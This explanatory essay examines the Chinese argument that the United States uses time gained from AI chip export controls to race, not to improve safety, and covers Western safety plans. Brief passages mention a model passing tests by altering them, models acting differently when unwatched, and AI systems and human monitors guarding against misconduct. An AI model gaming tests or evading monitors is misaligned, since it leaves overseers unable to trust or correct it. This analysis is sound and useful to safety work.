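# The Chinese argument that the United States uses the time gained by chip controls to race

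## Chip controls and the claim that they buy time for safety

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Washington defends the restrictions on grounds of national security. Some Western advocates of AI safety also support them because they think that American developers, if well ahead of Chinese ones, can slow down and make advanced AI safe before anyone builds it. Chinese commentators reply that the United States instead uses whatever time it gains to build more capable AI faster. The most obvious evidence for their view is the deregulation that followed Donald Trump's return to office in 2025, along with an AI Action Plan for winning what his administration called a race.

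### Why chips give Washington a lever

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. To make one, a developer runs an enormous amount of data through a program and adjusts billions of numerical settings, called parameters, until the program performs well. A common rule of thumb for language models is that this takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each word-fragment of training text, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, the run takes about 17 days with 10,000 chips and nearly six months with 1,000.

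Chip controls can buy time because a shortage of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, slows a competent rival but does not necessarily stop it. Developers need compute for experiments before the final training run, for the run itself, and for serving customers afterwards. A developer short of chips can make up some of the difference with more efficient methods or by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

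Chips are physical goods that can't cross borders in seconds as software and research papers can, and very few firms can make the best ones. Nvidia in California designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and one Dutch firm, ASML, builds the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need. The whole supply chain relies on American technology, and the US government claims authority over some chips made abroad on that basis. In the opinion article *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, the historian Chris Miller calls privileged access to chips one important reason American companies lead. Compute denial is the policy of keeping advanced chips, chipmaking tools or rented processing power from a rival, and export controls are its main instrument.

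### The controls since 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced the first broad chip controls on October 7, 2022. They covered high-end AI chips, supercomputers and the equipment for making advanced semiconductors, and they restricted American citizens and companies from helping certain Chinese factories. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), published by the bureau, cited Chinese weapons, military decision-making and surveillance as the reasons. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022), the bureau held a briefing six days later at which it tied the rules to a broader aim, stated in September by Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies.

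A year later, on October 17, 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced tighter rules in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). Exporters could no longer ship the restricted chips to a third country if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. It remained unclear whether renting out time on a chip counted as supplying it "for" the renter. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that chip imports then rose sharply in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where new data centres sold computing time to Chinese firms that could not lawfully buy the chips.

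In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers, and placed new controls on the weights (the trained parameters) of some AI models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments.

The Trump administration first tightened and then loosened its restrictions on chip sales to China. In April 2025 it halted exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit under the American limits, and three months later it let them resume, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025). On December 8, Trump said Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to "approved customers" in China in exchange for a 25% payment to the US government, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS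 Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026). The payment is a tariff due when the chips enter the United States on their way to China.

The formal rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), followed on January 15, 2026. Officials would judge applications for the H200 and comparable chips case by case instead of presuming refusal. The rule capped shipments of a product to China at half the volume shipped to American customers, and required exporters to certify that Chinese orders would neither delay American ones nor take factory capacity from them. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, argued in a release from the bureau (2026) that such sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

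Fewer chips reached Chinese data centres than the decision allowed, partly because Beijing was restricting imports to favour domestic chipmakers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended in October 2026. It then stopped these sales and, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, disclosed the halt on November 17 without giving a reason.

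The day before, the administration had moved to restrict the rental market. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule, in force since November 19. Exporters anywhere now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies with a headquarters or parent company in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the regulators' measure of chip speed. About 570 chips at the January rule's ceiling of 21,000 units would reach it, far fewer than the 10,000 in the example above. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, with an exception for American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. Officials will consider applications for data centres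 with Chinese customers case by case, so the rule's strictness depends on their decisions.

The gap they are trying to close is large, though analysts disagree about its size. Miller cites estimates that Chinese technology companies get a fifth of their AI compute by renting it abroad. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* puts the share at roughly 30%. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast nearly a third by the end of 2027, plus another 7% from smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. Tencent's president told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and that the next generation of the company's model could take longer to develop. These are early statements from a company with an interest in seeing the rule relaxed, but they fit the expectation that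 having less compute delays new models.

Morrison Foerster read the whole period as a progressive tightening "in fits and starts". That is fair for the rules on paper, but the H200 decision matters for the argument about safety because a country can lose its lead by selling the chips that produced it, as well as by slowing down. In December 2025 Washington accepted a smaller lead in return for revenue and market share, and the exchange produced no safety work. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump has since suggested Nvidia might sell China its Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. Such a policy would preserve a gap between the two countries, a more modest aim than Sullivan's.

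The 2022 announcement does not list time for safety research among its reasons for the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that its aim is to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips, and it lists the dangers as weapons, espionage, cyber-attacks and disinformation. The claim that the controls buy time for safety comes from other supporters of the controls, who have a different purpose.

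### Alignment, and why it might need time

Alignment means making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. It is a separate task from making them capable because of how developers build them. Developers train frontier models by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than by writing rules for their behaviour, and a model can learn to score well in ways its developers did not want. For example, a model trained to write software may get its code to pass a test by altering the test. Developers can observe what a model does but have only partial methods for finding out why, so good behaviour during testing leaves some doubt about how the model would act if it had more power or could detect that nobody was checking.

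Developers can usually repair such faults in a weak system after release. The safety advocates worry about systems so capable that nobody could undo the damage.

More money and staff can speed up safety research only so far. Some faults appear only in more capable models, so researchers cannot study them until those models exist. They must then find the fault, devise a remedy, retrain the model and test it again, in that order. A month of delay is therefore worth more when models are close to the dangerous level of capability than several years earlier, when researchers have only weaker models to examine.

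The benefit of a delay is uncertain and depends on how hard alignment is. A few extra months would add little if alignment turns out to be easy and would not be enough if it is extremely hard. The case for buying time is strongest if the difficulty lies in between, so that developers could solve the problem but would not if they moved at full speed.

### A lead over a rival and time before dangerous AI

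The buying-time argument is that denying China compute enlarges the American lead and so leaves time for safety work. The lead is how far the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones, which published estimates usually give in months. Export controls act on this lead, which is easy to confuse with the other quantity in the argument, the time left before anybody in either country builds a dangerous system.

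In a hypothetical example, the United States would build a dangerously capable system 24 months from today at its present pace, and China would build one in 30 months without chip controls. The controls would delay China by six months, to month 36.

| Case | United States | China | First dangerous system |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls, United States keeps its pace | 24 | 30 | 24 |
| Controls, United States keeps its pace | 24 | 36 | 24 |
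| Controls, United States slows by 9 months | 33 | 36 | 33 |
| No controls, United States slows by 9 months | 33 | 30 | 30 |
| Controls, United States speeds up by 4 months | 20 | 36 | 20 |

In the second row, the controls double the American lead from six months to twelve, but the first dangerous system still arrives in month 24, so alignment researchers have no more time than before. They gain time only in the third row, where the United States spends its lead by slowing down. This gives them nine more months and shrinks the lead from twelve months to three. Without the controls, the same slowdown would have let China overtake the United States and build the first dangerous system. The last row shows the outcome that the Chinese critics describe.

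Let *U* be the month in which the United States would reach the threshold at its present pace, *L* its lead in months without controls, *c* the months that controls add to that lead, and *s* the length of the American slowdown in months. The first dangerous system arrives in month *U* + min(*s*, *L* + *c*). Controls therefore make no difference to the arrival date if the United States does not slow down (*s* = 0), or if its slowdown is shorter than the lead it would have without them (*s* < *L*). For example, a country that is six months ahead can pause for four months without chip controls.

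The controls add room for a slowdown longer than the original lead would allow, or the confidence to begin one at all. The confidence may matter more in practice, since no government would willingly let its lead shrink to nothing. If Washington insists on staying six months ahead at all times, a six-month lead leaves no room to slow down, while a twelve-month lead leaves six months. Advocates' main argument for the controls is that a larger lead gives the United States an option to slow down that it would otherwise be afraid to use. That option can be worth holding for years, and a sensible leader might save it until near the end because the late months are the valuable ones, but it improves safety only if someone eventually uses it.

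The example omits considerations on both sides. It treats the two dates as independent, but Chinese developers who rely on distillation learn partly from American models. An American slowdown would therefore slow them too, and would shrink the lead by less than the table implies. For people who mainly fear what the Chinese government would do with advanced AI, the controls may also have value without any slowdown, because they delay the Chinese system from month 30 to month 36. That delay benefits American security but does not change the danger from the first system.

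However, denying China compute may bring the American date forward. The conditions in the January 2026 rule rest on the premise that Chinese and American buyers compete for the same limited factory capacity. If they do, some of the chips that China cannot buy will go into American data centres, and the American date will move from month 24 to month 23 or 22 even if no one in Washington has decided to race. The effect depends on how scarce chips are and could be small. But the export rules govern what American companies sell abroad and do not limit how fast those companies train their next models at home.

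## The Chinese argument and who makes it

Chinese commentators have mostly answered the buying-time argument in pieces. Put in order, the pieces make an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Advocates of AI safety defend the chip controls because a larger American lead buys time to make advanced AI safe.
2. A larger lead makes AI safer only if the leader slows down or moves resources from capabilities to safety.
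3. The US government and American AI companies do neither, and use the lead to build more capable AI faster.
4. The safety defence of the controls therefore fails.

This ordering is a reconstruction, because none of the speakers below set out the whole chain. Chinese officials, state media, scholars and engineers commented often on American AI policy between January 2025 and August 2026. Several complained that Washington had put power ahead of safety, but very few mentioned that anyone in the West supports the controls as a way to buy time. Most concluded instead that Americans talk about safety in order to hold China back.

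### How the steps fit together

The second premise follows from the earlier table, where a lead that the United States did not use gave safety researchers no extra time. Moving resources to safety usually slows a company down too. Suppose American developers use 95 of every 100 chips to improve capabilities and 5 for safety research, that their progress depends only on the number of chips, and that they reach the dangerous level in 24 months. If they move another 20 chips to safety, they need 24 × 95/75 months, or a little over 30. Their safety researchers get about six times as much compute over the whole period. But without the controls, China would reach the same level first, in month 30. The controls delay China until month 36, so the Americans can move the chips and still get there first.

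A company could instead pay for more safety research with new money, without slowing down. That would be welcome, but the company could have done the same without a lead, so the controls would deserve little credit.

The third premise is a sweeping factual claim. Showing that American developers are moving fast today does not prove it, because they might be saving their lead for later. A critic needs evidence about whether anyone in Washington or at the companies has promised to slow down at some point, and whether that promise would hold under pressure from rivals.

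Even if all three premises are true, the Chinese argument defeats at most the defence that the controls buy time. Some people defend the controls on safety grounds that have nothing to do with time. Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a newsletter post, argues that the danger of a catastrophe for humanity grows with the number of countries and companies that control powerful AI, and that the controls keep that number down. On this view, the controls could make the world safer even if the United States never slowed down, so someone who worries about proliferation can accept every premise and still support them.

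### Claims about motive and effect

The reconstructed argument is about what the United States does with whatever time it gains from the controls. Chinese critics often make two separate claims alongside it. One is that safety is a pretext and the real purpose of the controls is to contain China. The other is that the controls do not work, because Chinese developers find other chips or better methods.

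The argument about how the United States uses the time can hold even if the claims about motive and effect are both false. Everyone who supported the controls might sincerely want safer AI, and the controls might delay China for as long as intended, but American developers could still race. The people who gain the time may have different aims from the people who decide how to use it.

Proof of bad motives would not establish the argument either. A government that restricted chips only to contain China might still slow its own companies later, after a frightening accident, and researchers would have the extra months regardless of the policy's original purpose.

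If the controls have not delayed China, Washington has gained no time to misuse. A critic who says both that the controls have failed and that Americans are racing with the time gained must therefore mean that the controls worked in part, or for a while.

Early Chinese reactions to Dario Amodei combine these claims. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, is one of the most vocal supporters of the controls. In January 2025 he published an essay defending them after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model that rivalled American ones. Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* gathers replies from chat groups of Chinese engineers and investors, and translates one engineer's reply in full. The engineer argued that investors, supply chains and Chinese hardware would defeat the controls in the long run, but granted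 that they made the best chips harder to get and might delay some breakthroughs. A delay is all that the buying-time argument requires of the controls. The argument then depends on whether the United States would do anything safer with the months it gained, which the engineer did not dispute.

GenAI Assembling's *Why is Anthropic's CEO so hostile towards DeepSeek and Chinese AI?* questioned Amodei's motives instead. The article described "a hint of hypocrisy" in a scientist known for his concern about safety who now wanted a chip embargo. This criticism is about Amodei's character and doesn't depend on whether American companies keep training new models.

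### Officials and state media

China's most senior officials have responded to American policy mainly by promoting an alternative. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke report in The Wire China that in February 2025, on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit, Chinese institutions launched a government-supported national AI safety association and proposed international work on preventing serious risks. That July, three days after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, China's foreign ministry released a plan for global AI governance, which Premier Li Qiang presented in Shanghai. A year later, Xi Jinping said in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026).

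The solo performer is plainly the United States, but a call for cooperation does not depend on any claim about time. It would make as much sense if Washington were using its lead responsibly. Graham Webster, a Stanford scholar of Chinese technology policy who attended the 2025 conference in Shanghai, went further. In an interview in *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan* (Hendrix, 2025), he contrasted the cooperative tone of the Chinese plan with the American aim of winning a race. He also said that nobody could contain a danger from advanced AI if the Americans left their companies unrestrained. Webster thought it was probably a coincidence that the Chinese and American plans appeared so close together, and he called the Chinese one "pretty fluffy". He said China had detailed rules for AI products already on its market but few that dealt with the dangers of future frontier models.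 China may still be right about American conduct, but its criticism does not show that it would have used a lead any better.

State media have been blunter and have focused more on motive. On May 14, 2026, Anthropic published a policy paper that described a future in which the United States keeps a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, and recommended tighter chip controls to achieve it. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (Liang and Hu, 2026) replied in *Science and Technology Daily*, which the Chinese science ministry publishes. It accused the company of talking up its own technology, using Washington to weaken its competitors and seeking sales abroad. As evidence, it cited figures that put Anthropic's prices at two to three times OpenAI's for comparable work and at dozens of times DeepSeek's.

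High prices do give Anthropic a reason to fear cheaper Chinese models. But the company had said it wanted a lead of 12 to 24 months, and Liang and Hu did not ask the obvious question of what American developers would do with that time. They stated none of the three premises.

The closest official match to the third premise is *Anthropic得了美国病* ("Anthropic has caught the American disease"), posted on August 30, 2026, by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天). This social media account is affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV and often signals official thinking, according to Perfil's *China fija condiciones para negociar sobre IA con EE.UU*. The post argues that the US government should be the firmest guardian of safety limits but has repeatedly given way to preserve American technological dominance. It cites an executive order on frontier models from earlier in the year. According to the post, the period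 of government access before a model's release fell from 90 days in the first version to 30 in the last, and the final text stressed that participation was voluntary.

This evidence fits the argument unusually well because it is literally about time. Officials could have taken more days to examine a model but chose fewer. The evidence is limited, though, because the order still gave the government a look at models before the public got them, and the change weakened a proposal rather than removing an existing safeguard. It shows how cautious the government was at release, but much less about whether companies would slow down the training of the next model.

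Yuyuan Tantian did not connect any of this to the case for buying time. It discussed chip controls as part of a plan by Amodei for a coalition of democracies to dominate AI, with his company at the centre. It also cited Stanford's AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at about 2.7%, as a sign that time was against Anthropic. That point is closer to the claim about effect.

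Their practical demands were about reciprocity. Before asking China to restrict dangerous models, the United States should investigate its own companies, publish what it finds and accept outside audits. Both countries should then agree on which capabilities are dangerous and leave ordinary commercial competition alone. These demands don't require Washington to slow down, and slowing down by a year would not by itself meet them.

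Perfil, citing Bloomberg, reports that some Chinese officials increasingly fear that Anthropic's Mythos model could be used as an offensive weapon against their country. If that is their main concern, an American slowdown for safety would bring them limited relief, because a well-aligned American model could still attack Chinese networks if the US military or intelligence services told it to.

By September the account had come closer to arguing that the United States uses the time gained by chip controls to race. It accused Anthropic of wanting to slow others' progress while speeding up its own data gathering and rule-making, according to *央視「玉淵譚天」反擊 指用Anthropic等於把數據交給美國* in 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News).

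### Scholars and other commentators

Scholars at Chinese universities do not speak for the government, but they publish within limits it sets. Their essays are more careful than state media coverage and include more of the argument.

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, wrote in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* (Xiao 2026), first published in April, that Washington had moved from a primary focus on AI safety towards "strategic competition and technological control". This is a mild version of the third premise as it applies to the government. Her evidence was a congressional report on Chinese AI, the American drive to export complete AI systems, and joint action by OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet against distillation. All three concern how Americans treat foreigners, and none bears directly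 on how fast American companies develop their models or how much they spend on safety. The evidence therefore supports a claim about Washington's motives better than one about how it uses a lead.

Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), by Yao Xu and Guo Borui, contains the most detailed Chinese reading of a safety advocate. It examines a June 2026 essay in which Amodei called for tighter chip controls abroad and, at home, compulsory outside testing of the largest models, with the government able to block the release of dangerous ones. The chip controls would enlarge the American lead, while the testing rule might make American companies use some of that lead for testing. Yao and Guo treated the testing rule as a business strategy. Anthropic already pays for such tests, they argued, so a legal requirement would cost it little and would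 burden start-ups, universities and developers of open models. They also noted that Amodei wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons only for domestic use, which would be an odd limit for someone concerned with the safety of all humanity.

Both points are fair evidence about sincerity. But a compulsory test that delays dangerous models gives researchers time even if it also enriches the company that proposed it, and the Fudan authors did not ask how much delay the rule would cause. A reader who starts from motive can explain away proposals that would count against the third premise. The better objection to Amodei's essay is that it contained proposals but no record of conduct. The episode that Yao and Guo discuss alongside the essay does not supply that record either. The day after the essay appeared, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users from two of its models,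 which restricted access to existing models without slowing work on new ones.

Commentators found stronger evidence about companies in early 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over safeguards that limited Claude's use in surveillance and autonomous weapons. Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* surveys the Chinese coverage. It included a good deal of gloating, partly because Beijing had come to see Anthropic as "the most hawkish AI company," as ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* puts it. But some writers also pointed out that in February Anthropic had dropped a commitment to pause the training of new models whenever they reached certain danger thresholds.

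This is the most direct evidence for the third premise from any Chinese speaker. A company that promises to pause is promising to use up its lead if necessary, so withdrawing the promise leaves it freer to race. The commentators instead used the evidence to argue about who controls American technology, and concluded that the state's priorities always override a company's ethics. Gao Lingyun, a researcher whom the Atlantic Council quotes, concluded that "national security" had become a political tool for making companies serve the government.

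Reaction to the AI Action Plan also came close to making the argument. An article in China-US Focus, a site devoted to relations between the two countries, noted the plan's "aggressive deregulation", its tighter controls on rival countries and its removal of Biden-era safeguards. It also described how Washington meant to use its technological lead to export American AI to allies and turn a temporary advantage into lasting dominance. These are nearly all the elements of the argument, but the article did not mention time for safety research. Its complaint was that the plan would alienate countries that dislike political conditions and so lose markets to China.

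In their pieces, Yuyuan Tantian, Liang and Hu, Xiao, and the Fudan scholars do not mention Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order in January 2025, though it is perhaps the simplest evidence for the third premise. They used newer or more convenient examples, most of them involving Anthropic.

Western writers have come closer to making the whole argument. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, stated that the policy aims to "give the US more time to advance domestic AI capabilities". This is the Chinese claim about how the United States uses the time, but Chatham House presents it as a neutral description of the controls' purpose. Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, and Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China in 2025 that American companies were really racing one another. The companies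 cited Chinese competition when they lobbied against oversight, arguing that any delay at home would help Beijing. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the same story of a race with China through industry campaigns for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation.

If this account is right, it explains why the United States would not use its lead to slow down, which the Chinese statements do not. An official who believes the controls are necessary because every month counts will find it hard to accept that American companies should give up some of those months. But the account describes only lobbying and political argument, and a safety advocate can support the controls while opposing the companies on regulation.

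### Why the first premise is so rare

Critics who think safety talk is insincere have little reason to consider the buying-time argument on its merits. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* describes a conversation at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in the summer of 2026 with a well-travelled Chinese attendee who had worked around AI for years. When the ChinaTalk writer explained that Amodei supports export controls because he believes in liberal democracy and expects future AI to be enormously powerful, the man was baffled that there was nothing more to it. The article argues that political analysts in Beijing look for financial interests and coordinated plots behind American statements and often miss sincere conviction.

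The word "safety" also causes confusion, because the Chinese term *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials use it to include political stability. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Communist Party's political goals remain central to its approach, and cites standards issued by the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, as an example. For officials who think of safety this way, how many months alignment researchers need is a marginal question.

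Chinese readers may also encounter the advocates' case in a form that leaves out China. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026) examined 61 mainland sources on four prominent Western essays about advanced AI. Rivalry between the United States and China was central to all four essays, but only 43% of the sources mentioned it. Of the sources on Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), 18% mentioned it. One financial news service translated almost the whole essay but omitted the paragraph that named the Communist Party as a threat. According to the article, editors probably made these cuts themselves, without instructions from the state. A reader of such a version learns why advanced AI might be dangerous but not why an American would want a lead over China, and so has no reason to ask how the lead would be used.

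Pride may also play a part, although this is a guess. Accusing the United States of wasting the time gained by the controls means conceding that the controls held China back, and Chinese state media prefer to stress how quickly the gap is closing.

### Chinese voices who see it differently

The AI Frontiers survey is also the best evidence against treating Chinese opinion as uniform. It found that 85% of the sources took no position on the essays they described, and many appeared to take seriously the warnings they passed on about losing control of AI. The researcher concluded that there was "no coherent, state-led narrative" in China about AI powerful enough to transform society. That finding is based on coverage of four essays, mostly in technology and financial media, and predates the quarrels of the summer. Geopolitechs reported that even among the engineers who objected to Amodei's 2025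 essay, many thought he "isn't entirely wrong". Li Yan (李豔), of a Beijing think tank with ties to the state, wrote in September 2026 that Washington's attitude was changing and that the two countries could begin by working together on risk (*中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*).

Zilan Qian challenged the first premise on different grounds. In an essay that Silicon Ranch summarises and disputes, she argued that Americans should stop calling export controls "AI safety". She had met researchers who assumed that a person from China would want to help with work on the controls. She thinks the label damages the cause of safety in China because it makes the subject look like part of American foreign policy. Her objection does not depend on whether the United States races. Even if Washington used its lead wisely, the controls could do harm by making Chinese developers less willing to adopt safety measures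 or share what they know. Silicon Ranch replies that some institutions can work on controls while others talk to Chinese counterparts, and that Chinese companies have their own reasons to avoid a catastrophe.

Others doubt that there is much of a race to win. Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, reports what an unnamed expert from a leading Chinese university said at a meeting in Tokyo. The expert said that China had some interest in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work, but that it did not drive Party policy or most investment. The expert also said that Chinese companies were concentrating on robotics and other products that could earn money soon. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke reached a similar conclusion the same year.

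This view undermines an earlier step in the buying-time argument than the claim about how the United States uses the time. If China is not rushing to build the most dangerous systems, the American lead is longer than Washington assumes, and the United States could slow down for some time without new controls. But the testimony dates from 2025, and it may describe the government better than the developers. According to ChinaTalk, a researcher at DeepSeek wrote in September 2026 that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race".

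## The safety advocates' case for a lead

Western advocates of AI safety want a larger American lead for various reasons. Some would slow development and use the time for safety research, and some would trade the lead for an agreement with Beijing. Others would keep it, because they think AI is less dangerous when democracies have the best systems. A few care more about how many countries hold advanced chips than about who is ahead.

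Anyone who promises to use a lead for safety needs to say how much of that time would go to safety, what would trigger a slowdown, who would order it and how outsiders could verify it. Most advocates answer only some of these questions.

### Spending the lead on safety

In February 2025 Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk asked Amodei how a community that had warned for years about racing reconciled those warnings with export controls. Amodei said that if the United States and China were level, both would rationally keep pushing because AI has so much economic and military value. Opponents of any American law that slowed domestic companies would then object that China would jump ahead, and he called that objection "absolutely correct". He argued that a country can stay ahead either by speeding up or by holding back its rival. Speeding up leaves less time to be careful, whereas export controls widen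 the gap and provide "a larger buffer that we can use to govern the technology ourselves".

He also said that if the United States had a two-year lead, "maybe we can spend six months of those two years" making sure that American systems are safe. The country would then still be 18 months ahead. A six-month pause needs only a six-month lead, so the controls in this plan mainly protect the other 18 months.

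The two-year lead was a generous assumption. A few days earlier, Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* had estimated that DeepSeek's model came close to American models seven to ten months older. Using six months of a lead that size would leave one to four months.

On the question of who would decide, Amodei told ChinaTalk that Western companies "can all be brought under the same law", which he thought impossible between the United States and China. Without a shared law, if Anthropic slowed down alone for six months, it might stay ahead of DeepSeek but fall behind OpenAI and Google. But Amodei named no event that would trigger the slowdown and no agency that would enforce it, and he conceded that the approach "may be futile". He set a much higher bar for a joint pause with China, which he said would require convincing evidence of a danger to human civilisation. He said finding that evidence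 should be the "number one task" of people who want a pause.

Sixteen months later Amodei proposed a law that would fill some of these gaps. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes the compulsory tests that the Fudan scholars read as a business strategy. The tests would apply to every model trained with more than a set amount of compute, and would cover cyber-attacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and the automation of AI research. He compared the government's power to block a model to the Federal Aviation Administration's authority over new aircraft.

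This proposal has a trigger, a decision-maker and a check. It sets no fixed delay, because a safe model might pass quickly and a dangerous one might never pass. It also lets the government delay a model's release, which is a weaker way of using a lead than delaying its training. A company waiting for approval could use the model internally to help develop the next one, and the American lead in capability would then keep growing. Lost sales might slow the company down, and the test for automated research would at least show the government what was going on inside the company.

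How much time advocates can hope for depends on who secures it. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, arranged the possibilities by the political will they require.

| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
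| B | The US government, by securing a lead | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading AI company, by using its own lead | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with little support and limited compute | Whatever the team can manage |

Amodei's six months would fall within the range of Plan C, although he wanted lawmakers rather than a company to provide them. Under Plan C, the company would use its few months to reach the point where AI systems could take over the safety work. That handover might be "janky", or improvised and unreliable.

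Chip controls are most useful in Plan B, where the government relies on the US lead over China for one to three years of safety work. They help much less in Plan C if the leading company's nearest rival is American. If that rival is three months behind, the company has only three months to use, however far behind the Chinese developers are. Plan A doesn't require a lead, because an agreement provides the time.

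When Greenblatt and colleagues published a full version of Plan A, the most ambitious of the plans, in July 2026, he wrote that it "isn't likely to happen" but that pushing for something like it was worthwhile. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a survey by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (Zvi 2026), quotes this remark and summarises the lesser plans as the new publication used them. Plan B had become a fight with China, including sabotage of rival projects, to gain a buffer of time, and Plan C was called "Burn the Lead". Plan D was now a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and Mowshowitz thought the world was mostly still on that path. He made this judgement in passing and gave no evidence, but he is sympathetic to the safety advocates and still described American conduct much as the Chinese critics do.

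### Trading the lead for an agreement

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the policy paper that Liang and Hu attacked in *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a different use for a lead. In its favourable scenario, the lead has given Washington "significant leverage" over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts and expects them to go best while the United States has a large advantage.

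This argument has some merit, because a country that is far behind has more to gain from an agreement that restrains the leader. But the leader has less reason to offer one, and its lead gives it leverage only if it might give up part of that lead. Anthropic did not say what the United States should offer, such as slower training, chips or access to American models. It is hard for Beijing to tell whether Washington means to trade its lead or keep it.

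AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the full version of Plan A, is much more specific and would have the United States trade away the lead itself. The group, led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, recommends the plan but does not predict that governments will adopt it. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, in what is essentially an arms control deal. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would then take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". As Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* puts it, each country could take the time it needs without worrying that the other was cutting corners.

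The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explained how the plan would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). After several frightening advances in AI, an American president proposes joint regulation. The Chinese government shares some of the fear and knows it is losing the race, so a compulsory tie would improve its position. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and track down existing ones through sales records and the power consumption of large data centres. They move the chips to licensed sites that inspectors from the other side can enter. Equipment to monitor what the chips are doing would take another year or two to develop.

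Kokotajlo's group estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. The plan assumes that each side will cheat as much as it can, so the remaining 1.5% could go to a secret project. The group calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which limits how long the agreement can safely last. Treaties also collapse, and better chips and methods eventually let small groups train dangerous models, so the two governments could not wait indefinitely.

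In their plan for this time, the United States and China would raise a common ceiling on AI capability at the same rate from the early 2030s. In the middle of the decade, the two countries would stop at systems about as capable as the most gifted humans. They would keep these systems in sealed data centres and put enormous numbers of them to work on alignment, while other AI systems and human monitors watched for misconduct. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the period as "a cautious decade spent solving alignment".

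Critics of Plan A told Mowshowitz that neither government would ever agree to it, that its economic forecasts were far too rosy, and that superintelligence was not close enough to justify the cost. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, thought the plan did not go far enough. He called it the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but Mowshowitz quotes him as expecting that people who use AI to work on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. Soares would prefer a complete shutdown, and he values Plan A mainly because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to order one. If he is right, ten years of delay would not be enough unless the researchers also recognised that their methods were failing.

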